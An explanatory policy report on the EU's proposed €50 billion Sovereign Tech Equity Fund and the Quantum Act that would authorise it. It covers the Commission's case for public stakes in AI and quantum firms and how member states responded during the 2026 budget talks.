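# The EU's proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund: the case for it and the response

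## What the Commission proposed on 25 November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) that would buy stakes in European companies in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other technologies the Commission regards as critical. Officials hope the fund will reach €50 billion. The Commission presented the plan together with a draft law, the Quantum Act, that would give it the authority to set up the fund. The plan's stated aim is to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology.

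A quantum law is an odd place for a fund that could also buy stakes in chipmakers and biotechnology firms. Quantum technologies use physical effects at very small scales to compute, measure and send data securely. The Commission had announced a law on them in its quantum strategy of July 2025. In *Quantum Act*, a short outline that the European Parliament's research service published before the proposal, Évroux expected the law to coordinate research investment, build industrial capacity and secure supply chains. The outline does not mention an equity fund, so the fund may have been added late, though a document this short is weak evidence for that.

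### Terms for reading the proposal

An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, bought with money that the company never has to repay. Suppose a fund pays €200 million into a company that investors value at €800 million. The company is now worth €1 billion and the fund owns a fifth of it. If a buyer later pays €3 billion for the whole company, the fund collects €600 million, but if the company fails, the fund can lose its entire €200 million. With a research grant, the public body pays for a specified piece of work and gets no stake in the company.

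Officials mostly have in mind growth-stage companies, or scale-ups, which are past the start-up phase and need large sums to expand. *EU plans new Scaleup Europe Fund for AI and quantum tech* (Gülen, 2025) reported a "clear funding gap" in Europe for scale-ups that need more than €100 million.

A ticket is the amount that one investor puts into one company in one funding round. The European Innovation Council, an EU programme for young technology firms, writes tickets of up to €30 million, and the newer Scaleup Europe Fund goes up to €300 million, according to the investment news site HedgeCo.Net, relaying Politico in *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). STEF would write larger tickets than either.

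Public money crowds in private investors when it leads them to join a deal they would otherwise have passed up, and crowds them out when it takes a place one of them would have filled. The two can look identical because nobody sees what would have happened without the public money.

STEF would hold its stakes in companies directly, unlike a fund of funds, which invests in other investment funds and leaves their managers to pick the companies. The EU launched a €3.75 billion fund of funds for late-stage start-ups in 2023.

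### How the plan came out

The Financial Times first reported the fund, citing two officials. The Commission confirmed it hours later while presenting the Quantum Act in Strasbourg, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). Much of what the press knows about the fund's purpose comes from a Commission official who briefed reporters before the launch on condition of anonymity.

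Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, then told reporters on the record that the fund would reach beyond quantum to every technology the EU considers critical, and that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance". Accounts of her remarks on the fund's size differ. GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which she described €50 billion as the targeted scale, while HedgeCo.Net reports that she described it as a "starting point". A target is the total a fund hopes to raise, whereas a starting point suggests that more would follow. Under either description, €50 billion is an ambition that no one has committed to fund.

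### The fund in the draft law

The Quantum Act, a 94-page draft regulation, has the reference number COM(2026) 965, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026) reports that the Act "would allow the establishment" of the fund. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, a short announcement on its website, mentions the fund in one sentence below the headline. It states that the proposal "lays the groundwork" for the fund, without giving a sum.

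According to the fuller press release, which EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026) follows closely, the fund would provide "equity and similar types of financing" for technologies essential to the Union's technological sovereignty and economic security. "Similar" financing usually means instruments such as loans that convert into shares. The fund would also help pay for the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative, the Act's umbrella for EU and national quantum programmes, and for the Commission's earlier package of tech sovereignty measures.

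Sources describe the fund's scope differently. Politico quoted a phrase from the draft, "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF", which covers only quantum. The press release refers more broadly to essential technologies, and the Commission's published questions and answers, according to GeekRadar, list chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology as other possible uses. These descriptions are consistent if the Act authorises a broad fund and gives quantum firms a claim on part of it. Which quantum firms and projects qualify would depend on what "strategic" means. Elsewhere in the Act, market-ready quantum projects can be labelled strategic projects, which gives them easier access to EU funding, but it is unclear whether the label would also give them access to STEF.

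The draft contains almost nothing on funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, read the full text and reported that it sets aside no money for research or companies, leaving funding for both to the EU's next long-term budget. Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026) likewise cites the Commission as saying that future quantum funding depends on that budget and on the rules of the programmes it funds.

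The treaty basis is less certain. Évroux listed Articles 173, 180 and 184 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the indicative legal basis. Article 173 lets the EU support the competitiveness of industry. The other two concern research, and Article 184 covers programmes that only some member states join and finance. The Commission may have changed the list before it published the proposal.

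Most of the Act does not concern the fund. It would connect leading research institutes in a network, run "Grand Challenges" (funding competitions for engineering problems such as building quantum computers that keep working when errors occur), and build shared machines and test facilities. The EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, would be in charge of the work at EU level. Innovation hubs would give small firms engineering help, and every member state would get at least one acceleration centre. On security, the Commission and governments would monitor supply chains and coordinate the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. For certain digital purchases by public administrations, requirements would apply to tenders that start six months after the law enters into force. The strictest provision covers public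 purchasing. *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that morning, noted that leaked drafts had already pointed to a preference for European suppliers. Stanciuc reads the published text as allowing public bodies to buy quantum technology only from companies that no foreign government, firm or citizen controls, or from partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. On this reading, subcontractors would face the same test, and the European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would fail it. The Commission takes a softer tone in its questions and answers, where it says that control of the company is one part of the assessment, that international commitments also count, and that a single imported component would not by itself decide whether a bid qualifies.

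### What officials added

Almost everything that suggests STEF would be a large fund comes from officials' remarks. The anonymous official said the EU's existing offer lacked "larger tickets aimed to finance our strategic companies", and added that quantum firms often find the capital to scale outside Europe. Public money, on this account, would serve "as a catalyst to crowd in private capital". Officials also compared the €50 billion with an estimate of around €500 billion for the total investment that tech sovereignty would require.

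*EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026) describes a pool of public money from the EU, its member states and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, which would then attract private investors. In its questions and answers, the Commission says only that the Union *could* take a stake in the fund alongside governments and other public or private investors. The fund would own parts of companies, and its owners would share any loss on a company in proportions that nobody has announced.

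Private investors such as pension funds could buy into STEF itself or invest alongside it in individual companies. The €50 billion would support far more investment if it all goes into the fund than if the figure also includes co-investors' money. HedgeCo.Net describes a vehicle with an "envisioned size" of €50 billion, which suggests that the full amount would be in the fund.

Some headlines overstated the proposal. Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) assigned the whole sum to quantum, which would have to share it with several other industries. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) avoided that error but presented the full amount as EU investment, although officials want much of it to come from private investors. Parliament and governments are deciding only whether to permit the creation of a fund, and approval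 from both would not put any money in it. The phrase "€50 billion fund" is also misleading because it suggests that they are deciding on a fund of that size.

### What is still open

The Commission has left most of the design for later. These are the points on which a judgement of the fund would have to rest:

- The public share. If public bodies put in €10 billion, other investors have to find €40 billion; if they put in €25 billion, the burden is equal. No split between the EU budget, national treasuries and the EIB has emerged either.
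- The manager. The Commission says it will set up the fund with the EIB Group, the member states and others, which does not settle who would run it. For the Scaleup Europe Fund the EU chose EQT, a private equity firm.
- Voting rights. A fifth of a company can come with a board seat and a veto over a sale, or with no say at all. An investor that wants to keep a company in Europe needs some power to do so, and private shareholders may pay less for shares in a firm whose sale a public investor can block.
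- The choice of firms. Someone has to decide which companies count as strategic, and whether a European firm with large American shareholders qualifies. The Act's purchasing rules have a strict test of control, but officials have not said that the fund would use it.
- The division between technologies. Quantum companies have no reserved portion, as GeekRadar points out, and a single large AI firm could absorb more capital than many quantum start-ups together.
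- The sharing of returns. Public investors sometimes accept a smaller share of the profits, or take the first losses, to attract private money. Private fund managers will watch for these terms, HedgeCo.Net expects, along with the rules on who makes the investment decisions.

Companies also have no date from which they can apply. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) includes a cartoon of a giant €50 billion cheque dated 2028, with 27 empty signature boxes. The cartoon doesn't establish a timetable, but 2028 is plausible because the next long-term budget begins that year and any contribution from it could not arrive sooner.

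### The road to adoption

The proposal now goes to the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each can amend the text, and both must approve the same version before it becomes law. The Council decides on ordinary laws of this kind by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government alone cannot block the proposal. Negotiations between the two institutions often last more than a year. Because the Act is a regulation, once adopted it would apply in every member state without national laws to carry it out.

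The EU's contribution to the fund is decided separately, through the long-term budget, which needs the agreement of all 27 governments and the Parliament's consent. A single government could therefore hold up the money even after a large majority had voted to authorise the fund. National leaders had the budget on their agenda in the week of the announcement, and the size of STEF depends on what they decide.

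Governments that want to contribute to the fund would also have to find the money in their own budgets. The Commission and the EIB Group would still need to agree on the fund's structure with those governments, appoint a manager and persuade private investors to sign up. STEF could buy its first stake only after that.

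## The Commission's case for buying stakes in technology firms

The Commission began to make the case for such a fund almost six months before it proposed one. On 3 June 2026 it presented a package on technological sovereignty. The package contained two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 on semiconductors and the Cloud and AI Development Act on data centres and cloud services. It also included a strategy for open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and a roadmap for digital technology in the energy system. The European Commission's covering paper, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), gives the reasoning behind all four. It defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while it diversifies its suppliers and resists foreign interference, and adds that this does not mean isolation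 or protectionism.

Much of the argument goes back to a 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi urged the EU to spend far more on innovation to keep up with the United States and China, as Stanciuc recalls, and the Commission opens its June paper with one of the report's findings. Put at its strongest, the case for public stakes has five premises:

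1. Europe relies on foreign suppliers for chips, cloud services, computing power and advanced AI models. The Commission documents this well.
2. Foreign governments can use that reliance against Europe. The Commission has examples, mostly from chips.
3. European companies could replace some of what Europe now buys abroad. This is partly an assumption.
4. When those companies need large sums, they move abroad or their owners sell to foreign buyers. The Commission documents a shortage of capital and asserts the departures.
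5. Public money, invested in return for shares, would keep them in Europe. This is a prediction.

### Reliance and the risk it carries

The European Commission's main figure is that suppliers from outside the EU account for more than 80% of the digital goods, services and infrastructure that Europe uses, and of the intellectual property behind them. For this, the Commission cites the Draghi report and its own 2025 review of Europe's digital targets. Virkkunen repeated the figure in June and called the reliance "a serious problem for supply security in Europe", according to Startmag's *Microchips, data centers, and a sovereign fund*. The figure is hard to use, though, because it combines things as different as office software and patents, does not distinguish a supplier in Japan from one in China, and does not show how quickly a European buyer could switch.

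Figures for individual markets are more useful. The EU makes around 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends on the United States and East Asia for both ordinary and advanced chips. In cloud computing, European providers' share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. The European Commission also cites an estimate that the EU spends €264 billion a year on mostly American commercial IT products and services, from a study by Asterès Research for Cigref, a French association of large IT users. The Commission is less specific about AI, referring to reliance on foreign suppliers for "essential AI hardware and solutions", but few dispute that Europe depends on American models.

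The second premise is that relying on foreign technology has become dangerous, because governments increasingly use export controls, sanctions and limits on investment to put pressure on one another. One of the Commission's examples is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government intervened in the company, and the tensions that followed disrupted chip supplies. The Commission writes that recent chip shortages have affected carmakers, healthcare equipment and energy infrastructure. Its worry about cloud services is that foreign authorities could use their own laws to reach European data. Von der Leyen made the broadest version of the argument in June, when she said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies behind its hospitals, energy networks and services.

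The Commission gives no probability for any of this, and one would be hard to estimate. The Nexperia case shows that a dispute between governments can interrupt supply, and it fits an argument about ownership because the dispute arose over a foreign-owned company. It is much weaker evidence on whether Washington would ever cut Europe off from cloud services or AI models. The argument resembles the one for buying insurance, in that it can be worth paying to guard against an unlikely event, but the premise doesn't establish how much to pay.

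### European replacements

The European Commission names several companies that already sell alternatives. Mistral AI, in France, develops large language models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Nextcloud, in Germany, makes software that lets organisations host their own files and collaboration tools. Odoo, a Belgian maker of business software, has over 13 million users and a valuation of €5 billion. European products therefore exist in several of the markets where dependence is greatest, but it is unclear whether buyers would switch to them in large numbers.

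Two of the Commission's own figures give reason for doubt. European cloud providers lost about half their market share as the market grew. The first European Chips Act, which came into force in 2023, led to around €80 billion in announced public and private investment. About €52 billion of that is under way, yet the EU still makes only about a tenth of the world's chips. Chip factories take years to build, so it is too early to call the Act a failure. But Startmag reports that it also did too little to create a market for European chips, and the Chips Act 2.0 is meant to raise demand for them. The Commission therefore seems to accept that European suppliers need customers as much as capital.

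### Companies that leave

Officials rely most on the fourth premise. The European Commission wrote in June that AI and quantum companies "increasingly relocate outside Europe" as foreign investors finance them during their fastest growth or other firms take them over. Virkkunen came close to making a promise in November when she said that no company should be "obliged" to leave for lack of finance. In support, officials cite the EU's 5% share of venture capital funds raised worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States.

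That figure measures money, and the Commission does not give a count of the companies that have left. The figure also combines events with quite different consequences. A company in Munich can take American money and stay in Munich, which may do Europe no harm. It can move its headquarters to the United States and leave most of its engineers where they are. Or an American group can buy it outright and decide what happens to its headquarters and engineers.

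Virkkunen's word "obliged" also limits the claim to founders who leave because they lack finance. A founder might instead move to be near customers, or because the stock market elsewhere values technology companies more highly, and a larger fund would not necessarily change that founder's mind.

### Why shares and not grants, loans or contracts

The Commission defends the fifth premise mainly by comparing shares with other ways a government can support a company. It wants to go beyond "the traditional funding model based on grants". A grant is spent once, and if the company succeeds, its owners keep the gain. A public shareholder receives part of that gain and can reinvest it. The Commission describes a one-off injection of public capital that might start such a cycle, with some of the returns possibly going to the EU budget. The cycle depends on the fund choosing enough successful companies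 to have money to reinvest.

European companies depend mostly on ordinary debt, which the Commission considers unsuitable for early-stage innovation and for very large projects. If a public lender and a public shareholder each put €100 million into each of ten young companies and four fail, both lose €400 million. At 8% interest, the lender then receives only €48 million a year from the six survivors, while the shareholder makes up the loss if a single survivor's shares rise to ten times their price. Debt is also awkward for the company, which must pay interest whether or not it has anything to sell.

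Public contracts usually bring in revenue only once a company has a product. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank that called for an EU quantum sovereign fund in March, describes a deadlock in quantum technology in which buyers hesitate to commit before the products are mature, and investors hold back larger sums until they see credible prospects of revenue. Equity would let a company finish the product, and a public contract would then give it a first customer. Officials present the two as complements. Thomas Skordas, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, said in September that the Quantum Act should help companies grow through procurement, investment and better coordination of national programmes (Tar, 2026, *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*).

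The EU already has schemes that buy equity, so officials also have to explain why it needs another. They say it needs money on different terms. In Stanciuc's summary, STEF would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than the existing schemes. Officials cannot point to a neglected technology, because the Scaleup Europe Fund's remit already covers AI, quantum, semiconductors, robotics, energy, space and biotechnology, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025).

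The case for larger investments is the clearest. The European Commission writes that existing programmes work through small investments, loans and similar instruments, or funds of funds. In June it wanted a "co-investment anchor", an investor large enough to draw others into a deal. But it intended that investor "primarily for companies larger than scaleups", and for technology infrastructure in particular. This fits awkwardly with the fourth premise, which is about scale-ups. A fund that mainly buys into data centres and established firms could be worthwhile, but it would do little for start-ups that move to California.

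Longer holdings matter because private venture funds usually run for about ten years, after which their managers have to sell what they own and repay their investors. The buyer may well be a foreign company. An investor without such a deadline could wait to sell. The Commission speaks of "patient risk capital", though nobody has said how long STEF would hold its shares.

Riskier investments are harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. In June the Commission wanted the new investor to help fund "risky breakthroughs" and also to invest on equal terms with private investors, at market conditions. If private investors would accept the same terms, they may not need the EU. The Commission's best answer is that Europe has too few investors able to make very large investments, even in attractive deals. That is a reason to supply more capital, but not to take risks that private investors refuse.

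The European Commission compares the EU with China to show how small Europe's public investors are. By its count, China controls nearly 20% of the assets in the world's sovereign wealth funds, or $2.4 trillion, against $80 billion for the EU. The gap is real, but such funds usually invest oil income or foreign currency reserves, and the EU has no surplus of that kind. The Commission also mentions that Canada plans a sovereign wealth fund for strategic investments, and that the International Monetary Fund has called for European countries to finance digital innovation, energy and defence jointly. Joint financing could just as well mean grants or common borrowing, so the IMF's call is not an endorsement of public shareholding.

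The June text was tentative. The Commission wrote of an "urgent reflection" on whether such an investor was feasible and gave no size for it. It promised to consult governments and the EIB Group before presenting findings that "might be accompanied by a legal proposal".

### The €500 billion estimate

The fund's €50 billion target is a tenth of the minimum von der Leyen says Europe needs. She put the need at no less than €500 billion at the leaders' discussion in Dublin on 13 November, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The sources better support reading this sum as the cost of technological sovereignty as a whole than as the cost of AI alone, as it is sometimes presented. Xinhua and the HedgeCo.Net article both use it in the wider sense, and Kitson writes of "broader autonomy".

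Neither Kitson nor HedgeCo.Net explains how the Commission arrived at the figure or how many years it covers. The nearest thing to a breakdown is a set of estimates that the European Commission gave for the June package:

| Purpose | Estimated investment |
|---|---|
| Semiconductors | €120 billion more than now planned |
| Data centres | around €200 billion by 2036, mostly private |
| Cloud and AI initiatives, including public AI computing centres | €100 billion |
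| Open-source software | €2 billion over seven years |

These add up to €422 billion. Adding quantum technology, robotics and biotechnology may be how officials reached "at least €500 billion", though this is a guess. The estimate can hardly include the energy transition, because the Commission puts that gap alone at €400 billion a year.

If the guess is roughly right, most of the €500 billion would go into chip factories and data centres, and a small part into shares in young companies. Most of it would not be public money either. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the package's headline figures are mostly mobilisation targets, which are totals the EU hopes public and private investors will reach together.

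The fund's 10% is therefore better understood as a way to attract other investors than as a first instalment. For every euro that STEF invested, others would have to invest nine, and some of STEF's own money would be private. The European Commission wrote in June that the fund could mobilise "hundreds of billions in private investments", which is the right order of magnitude. Borrowing would help, since the owners of a data centre typically pay for part of it with loans, so the same equity can support a larger project. It would help quantum start-ups less, because they have much less to offer a bank as security.

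### Quantum: keeping a lead

The Commission wants to keep Europe from becoming dependent on foreign suppliers of quantum technology. Virkkunen argued in Strasbourg that Europe leads the world in quantum research but could lose the race to turn it into products, as it did with AI, chips and cloud computing (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bets €50 Billion on Quantum to Break Its Dependence*). No foreign supplier yet dominates the quantum market the way American companies dominate cloud computing. Buying a stake now might keep a European supplier in business, which should cost less than building one later.

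Europe has had ample public money for quantum research but lacks private investment. The EU and its governments invested more than €11 billion in quantum technologies in the five years before the EU's quantum strategy of July 2025, Xinhua reports. The strategy aimed to make Europe a leader in quantum by 2030 and to raise its share of the world's funding for quantum start-ups, according to The Quantum Insider's *Commission Launches Strategy to Make Europe Quantum Leader by 2030* (2025). European quantum computing companies attract about a tenth as much private money as American ones, according to Commission data cited in The Manila Times' *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* (2026).

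Military use gives governments a further reason to care who owns these companies. The European Commission's *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025) describes quantum as a "critical and dual-use technology", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Quantum sensors, for instance, could guide ships and aircraft when an enemy is jamming satellite signals. Science|Business reported that the Commission planned a roadmap for quantum sensing in space and defence, and schemes starting in 2026 to bring civilian quantum inventions into security and defence work. A government will be more reluctant to let a foreign group acquire the maker of its navigation equipment than the maker of its office software.

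Virkkunen's comparison with AI, chips and cloud shows that Europe has fallen behind in important industries before, but not that a shortage of equity was the reason. If customers who were slow to buy or a divided market mattered more, quantum companies could have the same trouble even with a public shareholder.

### AI: catching up before the market closes

In AI the dependence already exists, and the European Commission argues that waiting would make it more expensive to undo. It writes that AI infrastructure has "tipping points". Once a few platforms are large and busy enough, their lower costs, their data and the businesses built around them reinforce one another, and newcomers find it increasingly hard to compete. In the Commission's view, Europe can still reach such a point in computing and cloud services, but companies are already signing long-term contracts and choosing where to build.

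The best argument for larger individual investments is how much AI development costs. The Commission wants Europe to have AI gigafactories, computing centres each with at least the power of 75,000 advanced AI chips, where European developers could train the next generation of models. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that the EU plans seven of them for about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each. The largest single investment the Scaleup Europe Fund can make, €300 million, would pay for about 7% of one. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their time, also need large sums up front, because they have to pay for computing before they have a model to sell.

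The tipping-point argument can also count against the plan. American companies already hold over 70% of Europe's cloud market. If size reinforces itself as strongly as the Commission believes, that market may already have tipped, at least for general cloud services. The Commission says the window is still open but "narrowing", and does not estimate when it will close. It could close before the fund starts, because the fund has to wait for the next EU budget.

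## How governments responded

All 27 national governments have to approve that budget, and so far they have said much more about it than about the fund. Early reports name only one national leader, French president Emmanuel Macron, as a backer of the €50 billion figure. Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden, Italy and Spain have taken positions on how large the budget should be or what it should pay for, and Ireland wants Europe to stay open to foreign technology partners. It is not clear what any of these seven governments thinks of the fund itself. Their views on the budget are a poor guide, because a government can want the EU to spend less in total but more on technology.

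### The Dublin discussion

National leaders discussed funding for AI twelve days before the Commission announced the fund. They met informally in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for the first strategic discussion of AI by the European Council, which sets the EU's political direction. The Council's president, António Costa, had put competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international rules on the agenda, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) lists as guests Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, who was to speak about Europe's place in the industry, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who was to speak about safety, jobs and AI's effects on society.

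EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) describes a European Council steering note, a background paper for EU leaders. The note said that European investors had yet to match some large, high-risk investments, which are often funded by capital from outside the EU. Commission officials gave nearly the same reason for STEF later that month. However, the note proposed using money from the next long-term EU budget, in particular the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed programme for spending on industry and technology. STEF would instead be an investment vehicle with several owners.

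The leaders called for greater investment and closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), but did not set amounts. Costa wanted companies and public bodies to adopt AI faster, and Europe to reduce its critical dependencies and raise more public and private money. Macron also pressed for investment, and for quicker decisions. Informal summits do not adopt formal conclusions, so nobody could have expected a binding commitment.

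At the meeting where she gave her €500 billion estimate, von der Leyen also promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next one. The Commission announced STEF on 25 November, the day before the leaders next met, which suggests that the fund was at least part of what she had promised. If so, it came at a bad time, because the budget and a loan to Ukraine dominated that summit.

Costa said that the leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium. Xinhua links the meeting to supervision and international governance of AI, while EconoTimes describes a return to the subject as a whole. A discussion of AI's effects on society will take place at the EU's Social Summit later in 2027. The leaders could also discuss the fund in February, though no agenda has been reported. By then they will know whether they managed to agree on a budget in December.

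### France

*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, which draws on Politico, calls €50 billion "a figure backed by" Macron but does not quote him. Accounts of Virkkunen's remark about the fund's size differ, but Gupta gives a fuller version that reconciles them. In it, Virkkunen said the fund had a "target scale" of €50 billion and called that a "sufficient starting point". Macron may therefore have endorsed €50 billion as a minimum or as a reasonable target.

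Macron has backed a size for a joint fund but has not pledged French money to it. He cannot stand again when France elects a new president in spring 2027, and money from the next EU budget could not reach the fund before 2028. His successor will therefore probably decide how much France contributes, if anything.

The fund matches part of a position that Macron has held for some time. In Dublin he wrote on X that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. STEF would provide capital, some of which might pay for computing centres, but it would do nothing directly about customers. Macron had already gone further on that point in June, in a speech for the tenth anniversary of VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) reported that he urged Europeans to prefer European technology and support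 open-source software, and warned that they would otherwise become consumers of technology made by others.

The speech came at the end of a week in which, according to Lellouche, Europe lost access to Claude Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. The loss is a more direct example of dependence on American AI than the Nexperia dispute, which the Commission had used to make its case earlier that month.

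On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the Tech Creators summit at the Élysée Palace, after a joint meeting of their governments. Other European leaders and business executives attended. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) gives the aim as helping European technology scale up as global competition accelerates, and names eight companies as the "Tech Creators": Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. All except Mistral are long-established listed companies, so they can raise large sums without a public fund. If STEF is mainly for scale-ups, these seven are not obvious candidates for its investment, and might matter more as co-investors or as buyers of younger companies' products.

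The day produced an industry appeal, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), and the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI. According to González's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026), the political and business leaders in Paris presented Europe's industrial strength as its main competitive advantage. Macron called for more public and private investment in AI, as Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported the next day, and warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models. His call for investment is consistent with support for STEF but does not show that he had the fund in mind.

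### Ireland and American suppliers

Many large American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish government has more to lose than most if Europe turns away from them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes Ireland's situation as delicate, but its evidence does not fully support its headline. The article quotes Niamh Smyth, Ireland's AI minister, who wants Europe to shape its digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation" and to trusted partners. Smyth said this in 2025, about a year before the Commission proposed the fund, and the quotation does not name American companies.

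The concern also applies more to the Quantum Act's purchasing rules than to STEF. The fund would buy shares in European companies and would not stop anyone from buying American products. The purchasing rules might prevent such purchases, if Stanciuc is right that the European subsidiaries of American groups would fail the rules' test of control. Ireland could therefore support the fund and still object to the law that would authorise it. France, given Macron's speech in June, might like the purchasing rules at least as much as the fund. Since both are in one regulation, governments can trade changes to one for support on the other.

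Ireland has a further reason to be discreet. It holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU until the end of December, so its officials chair the meetings where governments begin to examine the Act, and the chair normally acts as a neutral broker.

### The budget talks of late November

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. A smaller compromise from the Irish presidency failed in October 2026, and on 21 November Costa proposed about €1.78 trillion, roughly 10% below the Commission's proposal, according to Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*. The leaders met on 26 November for a planned two-day summit. They gave up after more than twelve hours, early on the 27th, and Costa cancelled the second day.

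Costa spent much of the first day meeting small groups of leaders, a format some disliked. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria boycotted some of these sessions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Executive Digest's *Reunião termina sem acordo mas foi passo necessário para aval em dezembro* (2026) reported that Costa called the summit a "necessary step" towards political approval in December.

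Zhu and colleagues and Hürriyet Daily News report these positions, all of them on the budget:

| Government | Position in the November talks |
|---|---|
| Germany | Costa's total is still too large; no new EU debt; priority for competitiveness, defence and security |
| Netherlands | A smaller budget; wants to keep its rebate, a discount on what it pays in |
| Finland | Priority for competitiveness and defence; the proposed cuts there go too far |
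| Sweden | A smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security |
| France | The proposed cuts are a "strategic mistake" that would limit investment in industry |
| Italy and Spain | More money for farming and regional development |

The first four, along with Austria, Belgium and Denmark, form a group of seven "frugal" states that want a smaller budget. Most of the seven pay more into the budget than they receive. They may not oppose the fund, however. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both want the EU to give priority to competitiveness, the part of the budget most likely to pay for STEF. Jetten's government also wants the EU to spend less, but five days after the failed summit it was helping Macron promote European technology companies in Paris.

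Countries that want to protect other spending may be a greater obstacle. Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania are among the 17 members of the Friends of Cohesion, a group that defends farm subsidies and regional development funds. If the total budget shrinks and these items do not, the cuts have to fall elsewhere. Costa's plan would already cut the Commission's proposal for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%, compared with 10% for the budget as a whole. But after inflation, it would also reduce farm income support and regional funding below today's levels. The Friends of Cohesion therefore have little reason to offer further cuts so that the EU can buy shares in technology companies, most of which may be in richer regions.

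Ireland's position is again unclear. Its prime minister, Micheál Martin, has opposed cuts to farm subsidies and rejected a digital tax, NewsIreland.EU reports. Neither stance concerns equity stakes, though opposing the subsidy cuts adds to the pressure on the rest of the budget.

### What the dispute means for the fund

The Commission has not named the budget line that would fund the EU's share of STEF. The European Competitiveness Fund is the most plausible candidate, because it falls within the competitiveness part of the budget and the Dublin steering note already suggested it for AI. The other public sources that officials mention, national treasuries and the EIB, are outside the EU budget. Joint borrowing could supply more, but that is unlikely because Merz has refused new EU debt.

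The public money needed is small compared with the sums in dispute. Gupta reports that officials hope for six private euros for every public one, which he calculates would put the public share at about €7 billion. Even if all of that came from the EU budget, it would be 0.4% of Costa's €1.78 trillion, or €1 billion a year for seven years. The leaders could fund this from a smaller budget if they wanted to. The public share would be considerably larger if private investors contributed less.

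Unanimity is the bigger problem, because it lets any government hold up the whole budget over something unrelated to technology. Germany has made its support conditional on all 27 member states helping to finance Ukraine. The Netherlands can hold out for its rebate, and any of the Friends of Cohesion can hold out for farm money. STEF could lose its EU contribution, or wait years for it, even if no leader objects to the fund.

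The Quantum Act is much less vulnerable to opposition from the frugal states. Even if all seven voted against it, which none has said it would do, the Act could still pass. The other 20 member states have about 68% of the EU's population, just above the 65% that a qualified majority requires.

The leaders will try again in Brussels on 17 and 18 December, and Costa wants a deal by the end of the year. Analysts cited by Zhu and colleagues warn that if he fails, the French presidential election could delay the talks until the second half of 2027. That would leave a few months at most to agree the detailed rules for each programme before the new budget is due to start. If the budget itself is late, the EU treaties carry over the spending limits from the final year of the old one. This makes it easier to continue existing programmes than to start new ones, such as the Competitiveness Fund. Parliament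 and the governments could by then have authorised a fund that the EU budget could not pay into.

Governments that want to move sooner could put in national money first, as several did for the EIB Group's fund of funds. As a smaller group, they would avoid the veto, but they would have to do without the other states' contributions and might prefer to invest in their own companies.

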